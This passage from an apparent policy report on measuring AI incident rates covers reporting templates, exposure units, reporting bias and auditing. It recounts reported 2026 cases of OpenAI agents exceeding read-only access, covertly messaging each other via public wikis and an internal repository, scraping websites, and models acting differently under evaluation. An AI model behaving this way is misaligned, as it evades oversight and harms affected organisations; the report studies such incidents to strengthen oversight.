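Three existing templates cover much of this record. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists key components for a mandatory reporting system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, sets out 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues drew on both for their 2026 template.

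| Field | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident number | No | No | Yes, linking successive reports |
| Occurrence date | Start and end | Optional | Start and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| Detection date | No | No | Yes |
| Internal escalation date | No | No | No |
| Model version | Through technical documents | Optional | Mandatory |
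| Test or deployment | No separate field | No separate field | Optional description of the deployment |
| Safeguards active | Yes | No | Optional |
| Near miss | Yes | Only as a "hazard" | No separate field |
| Severity | Seven factors, no overall rating | Five categories, mandatory | Estimates of people affected and economic damage |
| Exposure | No | Optional, in four broad categories | No |

Sidhu and colleagues' template is the best starting point for evaluation, mainly because it includes dates and a version field. But it has no separate field for testing, so the July breach would not fit it well. Dixon and Frase's template is better at covering near misses and safeguards that existed before the incident. Its "exposed population size" means the number of people harmed, so dividing by it would not give an incident rate.

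The OECD template works less well for evaluation. Only seven criteria are mandatory, and neither the date nor the system's version is one of them, so a researcher may be unable to tell from a complete report whether the incident came before or after a law. This may be because Perset and colleagues drew on four existing sources, none of which was designed for calculating incident rates. They started with 88 candidate criteria from those sources, which included a portal for product recalls, kept the 10 that appeared in at least three, and added 19 others. The OECD allows authorities to make more criteria mandatory, and they should start with the date and the system's version.

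An evaluator needs incident reports to record dates, versions, settings, safeguards, severity and whether the event was a near miss. To respond to an incident, an authority also needs a telephone number and the steps to reproduce the fault, but these are of little use to an evaluator. Causes and corrective actions mainly help other developers learn, although an evaluator can also use the date of a corrective action to tell when a safeguard began.

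If developers report in stages, the initial report needs only an incident number, a contact, the immediate danger and whatever dates staff know. The authority should keep the incident open until the developer has filled in every evaluation field.

Not every incident needs a long investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. An evaluator would benefit more from a hundred short, consistent entries than from three excellent case studies.

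### Measuring exposure

Every developer should include exposure in each periodic return, because leaving out quarters without incidents makes the incident rate look too high. Suppose a developer's agents work 1 million hours in each of four quarters and have one incident that year. The true rate is 0.25 incidents per million hours. If the developer reports hours only for the quarter with the incident, the rate appears to be 1 per million, four times the true rate.

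A quarter with no incidents is also informative if the authority knows how much activity there was. If incidents are independent and none occur in N hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N. A developer with no incidents in 3 million hours therefore probably has a rate below 1 per million hours, while a developer with none in 30,000 hours could have a rate of 100 per million hours and have been lucky.

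Several units of exposure are plausible, and each suits different incidents.

**Agent-hours** are a suitable measure of activity for breakouts and other failures of autonomous systems, but a faster model does more in an hour, so an hour in 2027 may involve more risk than an hour in 2026.

**Tool calls** are the times an agent uses a browser, a database or another tool. They are closer to the actions that cause damage, and software can log them automatically. But a developer that combines five steps into one call will cut its recorded exposure by 80% without changing what its agents do.

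The number of users is a reasonable measure of activity for harms from ordinary conversations, but a poor one for harms from agents, because a customer who runs a hundred agents all night counts the same as one who asks a single question.

**Evaluation runs** are a suitable measure of activity for incidents that occur during testing, provided that everyone defines a run the same way. The July tests could be counted as one run or 1,200. Agent-hours are less ambiguous, since 1,200 agents working without a break for seven days would have worked about 200,000 hours.

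The choice can reverse a trend. Suppose that a developer's incidents rise from 10 in one quarter to 15 in the next:

| Unit | Activity | Incidents per million units | Change in rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-hours | 2 million to 4 million | 5 to 3.75 | −25% |
| Tool calls | 100 million to 300 million | 0.1 to 0.05 | −50% |
| Users | 20 million to 25 million | 0.5 to 0.6 | +20% |

Every row is correct. Agents now have fewer incidents per hour of work, but there are more incidents per user because the average user gives agents more to do. Researchers should choose the main unit before they see the results, and publish the results in the other units too. For breakouts, agent-hours are probably the best main measure, with tool calls as a check.

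Developers also have to break exposure down by model version, setting and safeguards. Suppose agents have 20 incidents per million hours in testing and 2 in deployment. If testing falls from half of all hours to a tenth, the overall rate drops from 11 to 3.8 even though neither setting has become safer.

### Estimating trends without complete reports

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha and colleagues) adapts methods from epidemiology to compare harm and exposure in two periods. The analysis starts with a precise question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. For example, one could ask, "Among frontier developers' agents that work in test environments, how many break out of them per quarter?"

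Researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately. They take a direct measurement from an authoritative source if one exists, combine partial sources if it does not, and turn to expert judgement if those are missing too. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the framework has researchers abstain. Otherwise, they compare the two trends:

change in harm per unit of exposure = (later harm ÷ earlier harm) ÷ (later exposure ÷ earlier exposure)

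The result falls into one of four categories. Harm is "escalating" if harm per unit rises while exposure grows or stays level, and "mitigating" if exposure grows but harm per unit does not rise. It is "concentrating" if exposure shrinks but harm per unit does not fall, and "receding" if harm per unit falls and exposure does not grow.

In their main example, the researchers estimate that US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its 2024 level. The paper inverts the fraction in this calculation but gives the correct result. The researchers classify the trend as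 mitigating, even though the number of harmful conversations rose.

They gave this classification a probability of 58.6%, with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. These figures depend on rough guesses about the error in each estimate.

The example is weaker than it looks because the harm estimate is calculated from the exposure estimate. The researchers multiplied exposure by the share of poor responses, which they took from OpenAI's figures for its own models. That share was 60% in 2024 and averaged about a third in 2025. The whole fall in harm per conversation therefore comes from OpenAI's figures and the assumption that they apply to other companies' chatbots. Mandatory reports could replace that assumption with each developer's count of poor responses.

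The framework also describes a change without identifying its cause, so evaluators would still need a comparison group or a long baseline. It works poorly for deliberate attacks because attackers do not report how often they try, and the paper's own cyberattack example was unclassifiable.

### Crash reports without miles

Automated vehicles are a longer-running example of an authority collecting data on incidents but not exposure. In June 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles with driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road. It does not require companies to report the miles driven with either system.

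NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90. Tesla's count may have been higher because its system was more dangerous, because its drivers used the system for more miles, or because Tesla was better at finding out about crashes. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the figures for miles or for the number of vehicles. The reporting order was still useful for its main purpose, spotting individual crashes that deserved investigation.

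The order does handle duplicate reports well. Several companies may have to report the same crash, so NHTSA's published data include an identifier that links their reports. An AI authority could do the same when a developer and its customer both report an incident.

California collects data on both mileage and collisions from companies that test automated vehicles on its roads. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* could therefore calculate collisions per mile and use that rate to check a series based on press reports.

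Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also published the miles its cars had driven without a human driver in each city. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) combined this mileage with the crash reports and estimated that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They could not have made this estimate from the crash reports alone.

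The result comes largely from Waymo's own researchers and depends on how they estimated the human crash rate. But because the company published its data, others can repeat the calculation with a different estimate. The 56.7 million miles in the data are too few to compare death rates reliably. At the US average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one death over that distance.

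Waymo chose to publish its mileage, but a company with a worse record might not have. If AI developers can choose whether to disclose agent-hours, researchers will probably have reliable incident rates for the safest developers and none for the rest. An authority should therefore require developers to report exposure, such as agent-hours, from the start.

NHTSA's later changes to the order also make its counts harder to compare over time. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies no longer had to report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles with no more than $1,000 of property damage, or driver-assistance crashes that had been reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. The amendment also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. These changes reduced companies' paperwork, but a fall in the total after June 2025 could come entirely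 from the narrower requirements. Researchers can still compare crashes that both versions cover, such as those that sent someone to hospital.

An AI authority that raises its reporting threshold could continue the old data series with little extra work by asking developers for a monthly count of incidents that meet only the old threshold, instead of full reports on them.

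## Telling a change in incidents from a change in reporting

Even if the definition of an incident stays the same, the number of reports can rise because companies look harder for incidents or become more willing to admit to them. Many AI policies encourage this. Mandatory monitoring finds incidents that nobody used to notice, and fines for failing to report bring in incidents that companies used to keep to themselves. A law that includes both could double the number of reports even while reducing harm.

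### The size of the bias

The size of this error follows from the reporting identity. Dividing by exposure gives

reports per agent-hour = incident rate × reporting share

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so changes over time add up:

Δln(reports per agent-hour) = Δln(incident rate) + Δln(reporting share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Δ means the value after the policy minus the value before. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the comparison group's change from the covered group's:

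estimate = [Δln(rate, covered) − Δln(rate, comparison)] + [Δln(share, covered) − Δln(share, comparison)]

If trends are parallel, the first bracket is the effect of the policy. The second is the bias.

A low reporting share does not bias this estimate as long as the share stays constant. A developer that always reports one incident in ten will still show the right trend, which is why *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats trends as more reliable than absolute numbers when biases are stable. The bias also disappears if the share changes by the same proportion in both groups, but a law that penalizes only one group for not reporting is unlikely to change the other group's share by the same proportion.

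Suppose that a law requires developers to contain their agents better and to monitor them more closely:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure, million agent-hours | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| True incidents per million hours | 0.5 | 0.4 | −20% |
| True incidents | 50 | 80 | +60% |
| Reporting share | 40% | 75% | +87.5% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 | +200% |
| Reports per million hours | 0.2 | 0.3 | +50% |

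Anyone who looks only at the number of reports will conclude that the problem has tripled. Dividing reports by exposure helps, but the resulting rate still rises by 50% even though the true rate has fallen by 20%. In natural logarithms, the true rate changes by −0.22 and the share of incidents reported changes by +0.63, which add up to the observed change of +0.41.

A comparison group removes only part of this bias. Suppose the true incident rate among uncovered developers stays flat, but publicity about the law raises the share of incidents they report from 40% to 50%. Their reports per hour then rise by 25%. Dividing the covered developers' ratio of 1.5 by the uncovered developers' 1.25 gives 1.2, an estimated increase of 20%, even though the law reduced the true rate by 20%.

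The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If a law suspended a developer's training after three reported breakouts in a quarter, staff who had already reported two would have a strong reason to call the third something else. A fall in the share of incidents reported from 75% to 60% would reduce reports by a fifth even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Before they see the data, evaluators should therefore write down whether they expect a policy to raise or lower that share.

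### What publicity does to reports

Medicine has decades of experience with this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps one database of suspected drug side effects and another of suspected harm from medical devices. Manufacturers must report the cases they learn about, while reporting by patients is mostly voluntary. The FDA warns against using either database to calculate how often a product causes harm.

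In May 2007, a published analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Reports of heart attacks among its users then jumped, even though sales were falling. A more extreme case began in June 2021, when Philips announced a recall of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down. According to the FDA, Philips had filed only 30 reports about the foam in the ten years to April 2021. The agency received more than 21,000 in roughly the next twelve months. Most of that increase must have come from a change in reporting, because the foam can't have become thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

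Some of those 21,000 reports probably described illnesses that the machines had not caused. Publicity can produce false reports as well as true ones, and the reporting identity has no term for false reports. Dividing reports by exposure also gives a lower bound on the incident rate only if every report describes a real incident. An AI register should mark each incident as suspected, confirmed or rejected, and record the date of each change, so that researchers can count only confirmed incidents.

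OpenAI's disclosures in autumn 2026 show a similar jump. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that its developer did not intend, together with six reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's admission that earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express) dates one of the six incidents to October 2025 and another to April 2026. A count by publication date would put all six in September, so any policy that began that month would seem to have increased incidents.

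OpenAI warned that the six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs" (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Its reporting framework is voluntary, and the company decides which incidents to publish and delays some more than others. *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* (Gulf News) gives targets of six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The most recent months may therefore look milder than they were, because the worst incidents take longest to appear.

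The number of organisations that OpenAI notified about its agents grew even faster. In late September the company said "dozens", according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. By 2 October the figure was more than 100, and Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the company was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. The total will probably keep rising while the search continues, even if there have been no new incidents.

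### Recording how hard developers look

The reporting share is the share of incidents that a developer detects multiplied by the share of detected incidents that it reports. If a developer detects half its incidents and reports 80% of those, its reporting share is 40%. Monitoring rules mostly affect detection, while penalties and legal advice affect reporting. Developers can record their monitoring effort, which at least shows when detection has probably changed.

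| Field | What the developer enters |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | The percentage of agent-hours that automated monitors covered, for testing, internal use and deployment |
| Monitors | The version of each monitor and the dates of any changes |
| Alerts | How many the monitors raised, how many staff examined and how many they dismissed |
| Staff time | Hours spent looking for incidents |
| Searches of old logs | When the search took place, which months it covered and how much data staff searched |
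| Route of discovery, for each incident | An automated alert, an employee, a search of old logs or a tip from outside |

The developer files the first five every quarter, including quarters without incidents. Dismissed alerts matter because some of them concern real incidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity, according to the timeline in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Staff traced it to evaluations and decided the run could continue.

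Recording how each incident was discovered lets researchers distinguish incidents OpenAI found by searching old logs from those it noticed at the time. Researchers should count the incidents from old logs in the months when they happened, but mark them separately. Otherwise, the searched months will look worse than later months that nobody has gone back to examine.

Adjusting for monitoring effort in a regression can give misleading results. Twice as many hours of review will not find twice as many incidents, and companies often start looking harder because something has gone wrong. Effort is then partly a result of the incident rate, and adjusting for it can remove some of the change that researchers want to measure. Adjusting for publicity has the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the number of Google searches to measure attention to deepfakes (realistic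 fake images, video or audio of people), but a real wave of fraud would also make more people search. The paper concludes that such statistical models are inadequate on their own, and uses them to inform a panel of experts instead.

A better method is to hold the monitor constant. When a developer upgrades its monitor, it can keep running the old one beside the new one for a few quarters. Suppose the new monitor finds 48 incidents in a quarter and the old one catches 30 of them. Only the 30 can be compared with the counts from before the upgrade. If the developer has kept its old logs, it can also run the new monitor on them to get a fuller baseline.

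This works less well if agents change how they behave. A monitor built to spot one kind of suspicious traffic may catch fewer incidents once newer models use a different method, so reported incidents would fall even if actual incidents did not. The most direct remedy is an audit that measures the share of incidents that get reported, for example by planting a known number of them.

### Incidents that nobody can hide

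Researchers can also choose an outcome with a reporting share close to 100%, since that share can't rise much. Road safety studies often use deaths partly because the police hear about nearly all of them, whereas they may never hear about minor collisions. The AI equivalents would be deaths, long outages of important services and confirmed intrusions into government systems.

Severe incidents are rare, so a study that relies on them may be unable to detect even a large effect. People can also notice the harm without knowing that an AI system caused it. In May 2026 the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search a large public database of facts, suffered a partial outage. The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates the service, later said that heavy traffic from agents it believes belonged to OpenAI may have contributed (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026).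 The foundation reached this view only after other organisations' disclosures prompted it to investigate, so a register of AI incidents would not have listed the outage until autumn, even though the outage itself was obvious.

The register should therefore record deaths and outages when they happen, with the cause marked as unknown if necessary. Investigators can then return to the list, and evaluators can check an increase in *attributed* outages against the number of all outages.

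### Incidents that the policy should not affect

Another remedy is to compare against a type of incident that is monitored in the same way but that the policy should not affect. For example, a rule that requires stronger barriers around test environments should reduce breakouts, but there is no obvious reason for it to change how often a model invents a source. If reports of both rise, better reporting is the more likely explanation.

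Researchers can remove one change from the other by division. In the example above, reports of breakouts per million hours rose by 50%. Suppose reports of invented sources per million hours rose by 75% over the same period. The estimated change in breakouts is then 1.5 ÷ 1.75 = 0.86, a fall of about 14%. The true fall was 20%, so this estimate is much closer than the raw figure and has the right sign.

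The calculation assumes that the true rate of invented sources stayed flat and that the share of incidents reported rose by the same proportion for both types. The second assumption is weaker, because prosecutors, journalists and a company's lawyers will care far more about breakouts than about invented sources. If the law fines companies only for hiding breakouts, the reported share of breakouts will rise more, and the method will understate the law's benefit.

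OpenAI's six September reports illustrate the check on a small scale. They range from models that invented data or a source to agents that used an internal software repository as a message board. A new disclosure rule explains why they all became public on the same day. A single safety problem is unlikely to explain it, because the types have different causes. To use this check regularly, an authority has to collect some incidents too minor to justify a report for safety reasons alone, but a quarterly count of each type would be enough.

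### What outside researchers found on DseWiki

A second source of incident data, independent of developers' filings, can reveal some of what those filings leave out. The episode on DseWiki, the German developers' site that OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard, shows what outsiders can and cannot find.

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the agents' messages while looking for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. People had edited DseWiki only 20 times in the previous decade, so unusual activity was easier to notice. Von Arx, Byrd and two colleagues published their findings on collusion.wiki, which now attributes about 17,000 edits to agents. Of these, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Many of the agents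 had names such as "OpenAIResearcher".

The agents were working on timed research tasks and were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They began posting on DseWiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. The timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 11 May date in some accounts refers to an earlier attempt on a different wiki. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

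The failure here was mostly in reporting, not detection. collusion.wiki traced visits to the wiki from addresses registered to OpenAI, starting on 21 June, and the agents' activity stopped the next day. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) states that company officials learned of the incident weeks before the public did and kept it quiet. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that it had considered the incident similar to others it had already shared, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A clearer duty to report might have helped where better monitoring would not, because the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for serious incidents but not for this kind, as Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident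 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out.

The researchers had the agents' public messages but not their internal reasoning, which OpenAI holds. They could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing, so they could not have filled in the "setting" field of an incident record. The wiki had not preserved every short edit, and some deleted pages cannot be recovered. The researchers also revised their totals. The current version has about 16% more edits than the count ABC Color gave in early September, and more than 3,700 agent names rather than 3,103. An evaluator who compared the early figure for one quarter with the revised figure for another would find an increase that never happened, so outside sources need dated versions as much as official ones do.

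Within a week, researchers had found at least ten more sites that the agents had used (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications*). Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, then identified 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had collected data between March and 20 September. The company had begun investigating only days earlier, after reports that the agents had hacked the Australian government and the US Department of Education (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

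News of one case led people to look for the next, so these searches were not independent. They also mostly targeted OpenAI's agents, which the Wikimedia Foundation says were the focus of its investigation. A rival whose agents behaved just as badly, but did not put the company's name in their usernames, would have a much better public record. These findings are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete, but weak evidence about which company has the highest incident rate.

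### Estimating the incidents that both sources missed

If two sources are independent, the overlap between them shows roughly how many incidents both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then see what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that developers report 60 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 30, and 20 appear in both lists. Developers therefore reported 20 of the 30 incidents that outsiders found, or two thirds. If they reported two thirds of all incidents, their 60 reports imply a total of 90:

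estimated total = developer reports × outside reports ÷ reports in both = 60 × 30 ÷ 20 = 90

The two lists contain 70 different incidents, and an estimated 20 more are missing from both, for a total of about 90. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 72 to 106 for that total. Researchers can repeat the calculation before and after a policy to estimate how much the share of incidents reported has changed, since that change biases a comparison of reported incidents.

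The estimate is sensitive to matching errors. If researchers fail to match five incidents that appear on both lists, the overlap drops to 15 and the estimate rises to 120. The lists also have to cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.

Independence is harder to achieve. Suppose a company files a report because researchers have already published the story. The incident then appears on both lists for a single reason, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Setting out the four groups shows by how much:

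| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer reported it | 20 | 40 |
| Developer did not report it | 10 | x |

The missing number is

x = θ × (40 × 10) ÷ 20 = 20θ

where θ is an odds ratio: the odds that a developer reports an incident if outsiders found it, divided by the odds that it reports one if they did not. If the sources are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 90. If θ is 3, the two lists missed 60 incidents, the total is 130, and the developers' reporting share is 46% rather than 67%. Dependence can also be negative. Outsiders may ignore incidents that a company has already disclosed, because there is nothing left to expose. At θ = 0.5, the total is 80.

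Researchers cannot estimate θ from the two lists alone, because any value fits the same counts of 20, 40 and 10. With a third list, such as incidents found by affected organisations in their own logs, they could estimate the dependence between pairs of lists. They would still have to assume that no further dependence links all three, which may be false because a famous incident is likely to be on every list.

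A changing θ harms an evaluation more than a constant one. Suppose both years produce the same counts of 60, 30 and 20, but the sources are independent in the first year and θ is 3 in the second. The estimate is 90 both times, while the true total has risen from 90 to 130. A wave of publicity like that of September 2026 could easily cause such a change in θ. To limit this problem, developers should file before they know what outsiders have found, and each report should say whether an outside tip prompted it. Researchers can then leave prompted reports out of the overlap and the developers' total, and see how much the estimate changes.

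Capture-recapture estimates only the number of incidents that both sources had some chance of finding. For outsiders, these are mostly incidents that left traces on somebody else's computers. The estimate therefore leaves out incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an internal repository, which people outside the company could not see.

### Bounds when the reporting share is unknown

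Often there will be no second source worth using. Researchers can still work out what the reports rule out. Rearranging the identity gives

true change in rate = change in reports per agent-hour × (share before ÷ share after)

with each change expressed as a factor. In the worked example, reports per hour rose by a factor of 1.5. The true rate therefore fell if the reporting share rose by more than half, and otherwise it did not. This break-even figure requires no knowledge of the share, and it gives people something definite to argue about. It also has a useful corollary. If developers were already reporting more than 67% of incidents before the law, their share cannot have risen by half, because it cannot pass 100%. The rate must then have gone up.

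Researchers can bound the change in the true incident rate if they have a plausible range for the share of incidents reported before and after the law. Suppose reports rose by 50%, and experts place the share between 30% and 60% before the law and between 60% and 90% afterwards. The earlier share divided by the later one lies between 0.33 and 1. Multiplying by the 1.5-fold rise in reports gives a change in the true rate of between 0.5 and 1.5 times, so the rate could have halved or risen by half. That range is too wide to be of much use to a legislator, but an audit could narrow it. If an audit narrowed the shares to 35–45% and 70–80%, the factor would lie between 0.66 and 0.96, which would mean that the true rate had fallen.

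If everyone agrees that a law can only have increased the share of incidents reported, a fall in reports per hour means the true rate fell by at least as much. Under the same assumption, a rise in reports gives only an upper limit on how much the true rate could have risen. Lawmakers who want a clear answer therefore have a reason to introduce better monitoring first and wait for the reporting share to settle before starting the safety rule.

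### Changing a definition without losing the series

The authority itself causes the false changes that are easiest to avoid. For decades the FBI based its national crime figures on monthly totals from police agencies. A newer system, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), records each incident in detail. In 2016 the FBI announced that from 1 January 2021 it would accept only NIBRS data.

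Under the old rules, police counted only the most serious offence in an incident, so a robbery that ended in murder counted only as a murder, whereas NIBRS records up to ten offences. This change was manageable because analysts can recreate the earlier series by applying the old rule to NIBRS records. Missing data was a much bigger problem. Nearly 40% of police agencies, including those of New York City and Los Angeles, sent no data under the new system for 2021, so the FBI had to estimate the missing figures. It estimated that murders rose by about 4%, but the margin of error was so wide that they might have fallen. The FBI accepted data in the old format again for 2022.

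For murders in 2021, people could instead use death certificates, which a different agency collects and which showed about 6% more homicides than in 2020. No such count existed for less serious crimes, so an evaluation of a policing policy that began in 2021 lacks data for its most important year.

An AI authority will have to change its definitions more often than the FBI did, because AI systems change faster. It can keep incident counts comparable over time by giving each definition a version number and having developers report under both the old and new versions for at least four quarters. Suppose that over those four quarters 40 incidents meet the old definition and 60 meet the new one. If developers report 72 incidents under the new definition the following year, the best estimate of the count under the old definition is 72 × 40 ÷ 60 = 48.

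That conversion assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, which is doubtful when each new model brings new kinds of failure. It is safer to have developers mark on every report which versions of the definition the incident meets. The count under the old definition can then continue for years with almost no extra work, at least for incidents that the new definition also covers. Where the new definition is narrower, developers also need to keep counting the incidents it leaves out.

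The authority should also keep accepting the old format until every developer has filed successfully in the new one. The FBI's experience suggests that a fixed end date is risky, because almost five years' notice did not get every agency ready. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so losing one developer's reports could remove a fifth or more of the industry's agent-hours from the data. The authority should also publish a list of who filed in each quarter.

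## Checking reports against independent evidence

A company's reports can become unreliable without anyone lying. When an AI agent opens a file it should not have, an engineer has to decide whether that was an incident or a configuration mistake, a manager whether it was serious, and a lawyer whether the law covers it. If reporting leads to an investigation and not reporting leads to nothing, people will tend to leave doubtful cases unreported. A new safety rule that attaches heavier consequences to incidents can strengthen that tendency and so lower the share of incidents that get reported.

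Pollution regulators have relied on self-reports for decades, and economists have compared those reports with independent measurements in several ways. Some of the errors they found are larger than the effects that policy evaluations usually try to detect.

### Auditors who work for the company they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure emissions and send their results to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested a different arrangement. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced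 visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned more. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

The engineers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles in the air), while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the re-checks fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut that figure by about 80%. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

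Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them than at the plants that had. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, because very few organisations can audit a frontier developer and a regulator will have to work with them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Re-checks, for example, do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to be rehired. A regulator that copied only the random assignment should not expect an 80% improvement. Even the full package left some false reporting. Auditors put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the re-checks found only 14% there.

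For AI, the equivalent would be an authority that assigns auditors from an approved list, pays them from a levy on developers, and has a second team repeat a randomly chosen fifth of their work. The auditors' fee has to cover the cost of doing the work. Plants in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

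Assigning auditors to AI developers is not enough if the two can do other business later. China assigned outside firms to operate its cities' pollution monitors, and the assignments were unrelated to how polluted each city was. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that in cities that went on to sign other contracts with their assigned firm, pollution readings dropped around the time of signing. AI auditors should therefore accept no other work from a developer while they audit it or for some years afterwards.

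### Automatic records and unannounced checks

China also automated its pollution monitoring, which left local officials less opportunity to alter the readings. Cities switched on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch. There was no reason for actual pollution to change on that day, but reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of particulates, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automated readings were correct, the old ones had captured only about 74% of the pollution.

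In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues add that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. If AI developers behave similarly, those with the most incidents will report the smallest share of them, and a ranking by reported incidents will make the worst companies look better than they are.

AI developers can automate their records more cheaply than a city can, because their agents already run on computers that keep logs. Every day, a developer could send the authority a hash of its logs, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits them. The authority would not see the contents, but an auditor could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the logs. When developers first adopt such a system, reported incidents will probably jump, as the readings did in China.

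Automatic monitors also have to stay on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021), Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for shutdowns that looked strategic and identified clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. AI developers should have to report when and why each gap in their logs occurred, and auditors should check whether the gaps coincide with the developers' riskier tests.

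Predictable timing causes a subtler problem. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particulates only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been good. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap at other sites disappeared when their monitors were retired. Local governments were also 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day, which suggests that some were helping to keep the readings low.

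The 1.6% average is small, but the distortion was greatest when a county risked breaking the rules. An AI audit that always falls in the first week of a quarter would similarly invite developers to schedule their riskiest tests for the second week. In an AI audit, the model may also change its behavior, not just the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight.

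Auditors can avoid both problems by examining logs from past days. If the developer logs everything and the authority picks the days at random after the quarter has ended, neither the staff nor the model has advance information about which days will be examined.

### A reported fall that monitors did not always confirm

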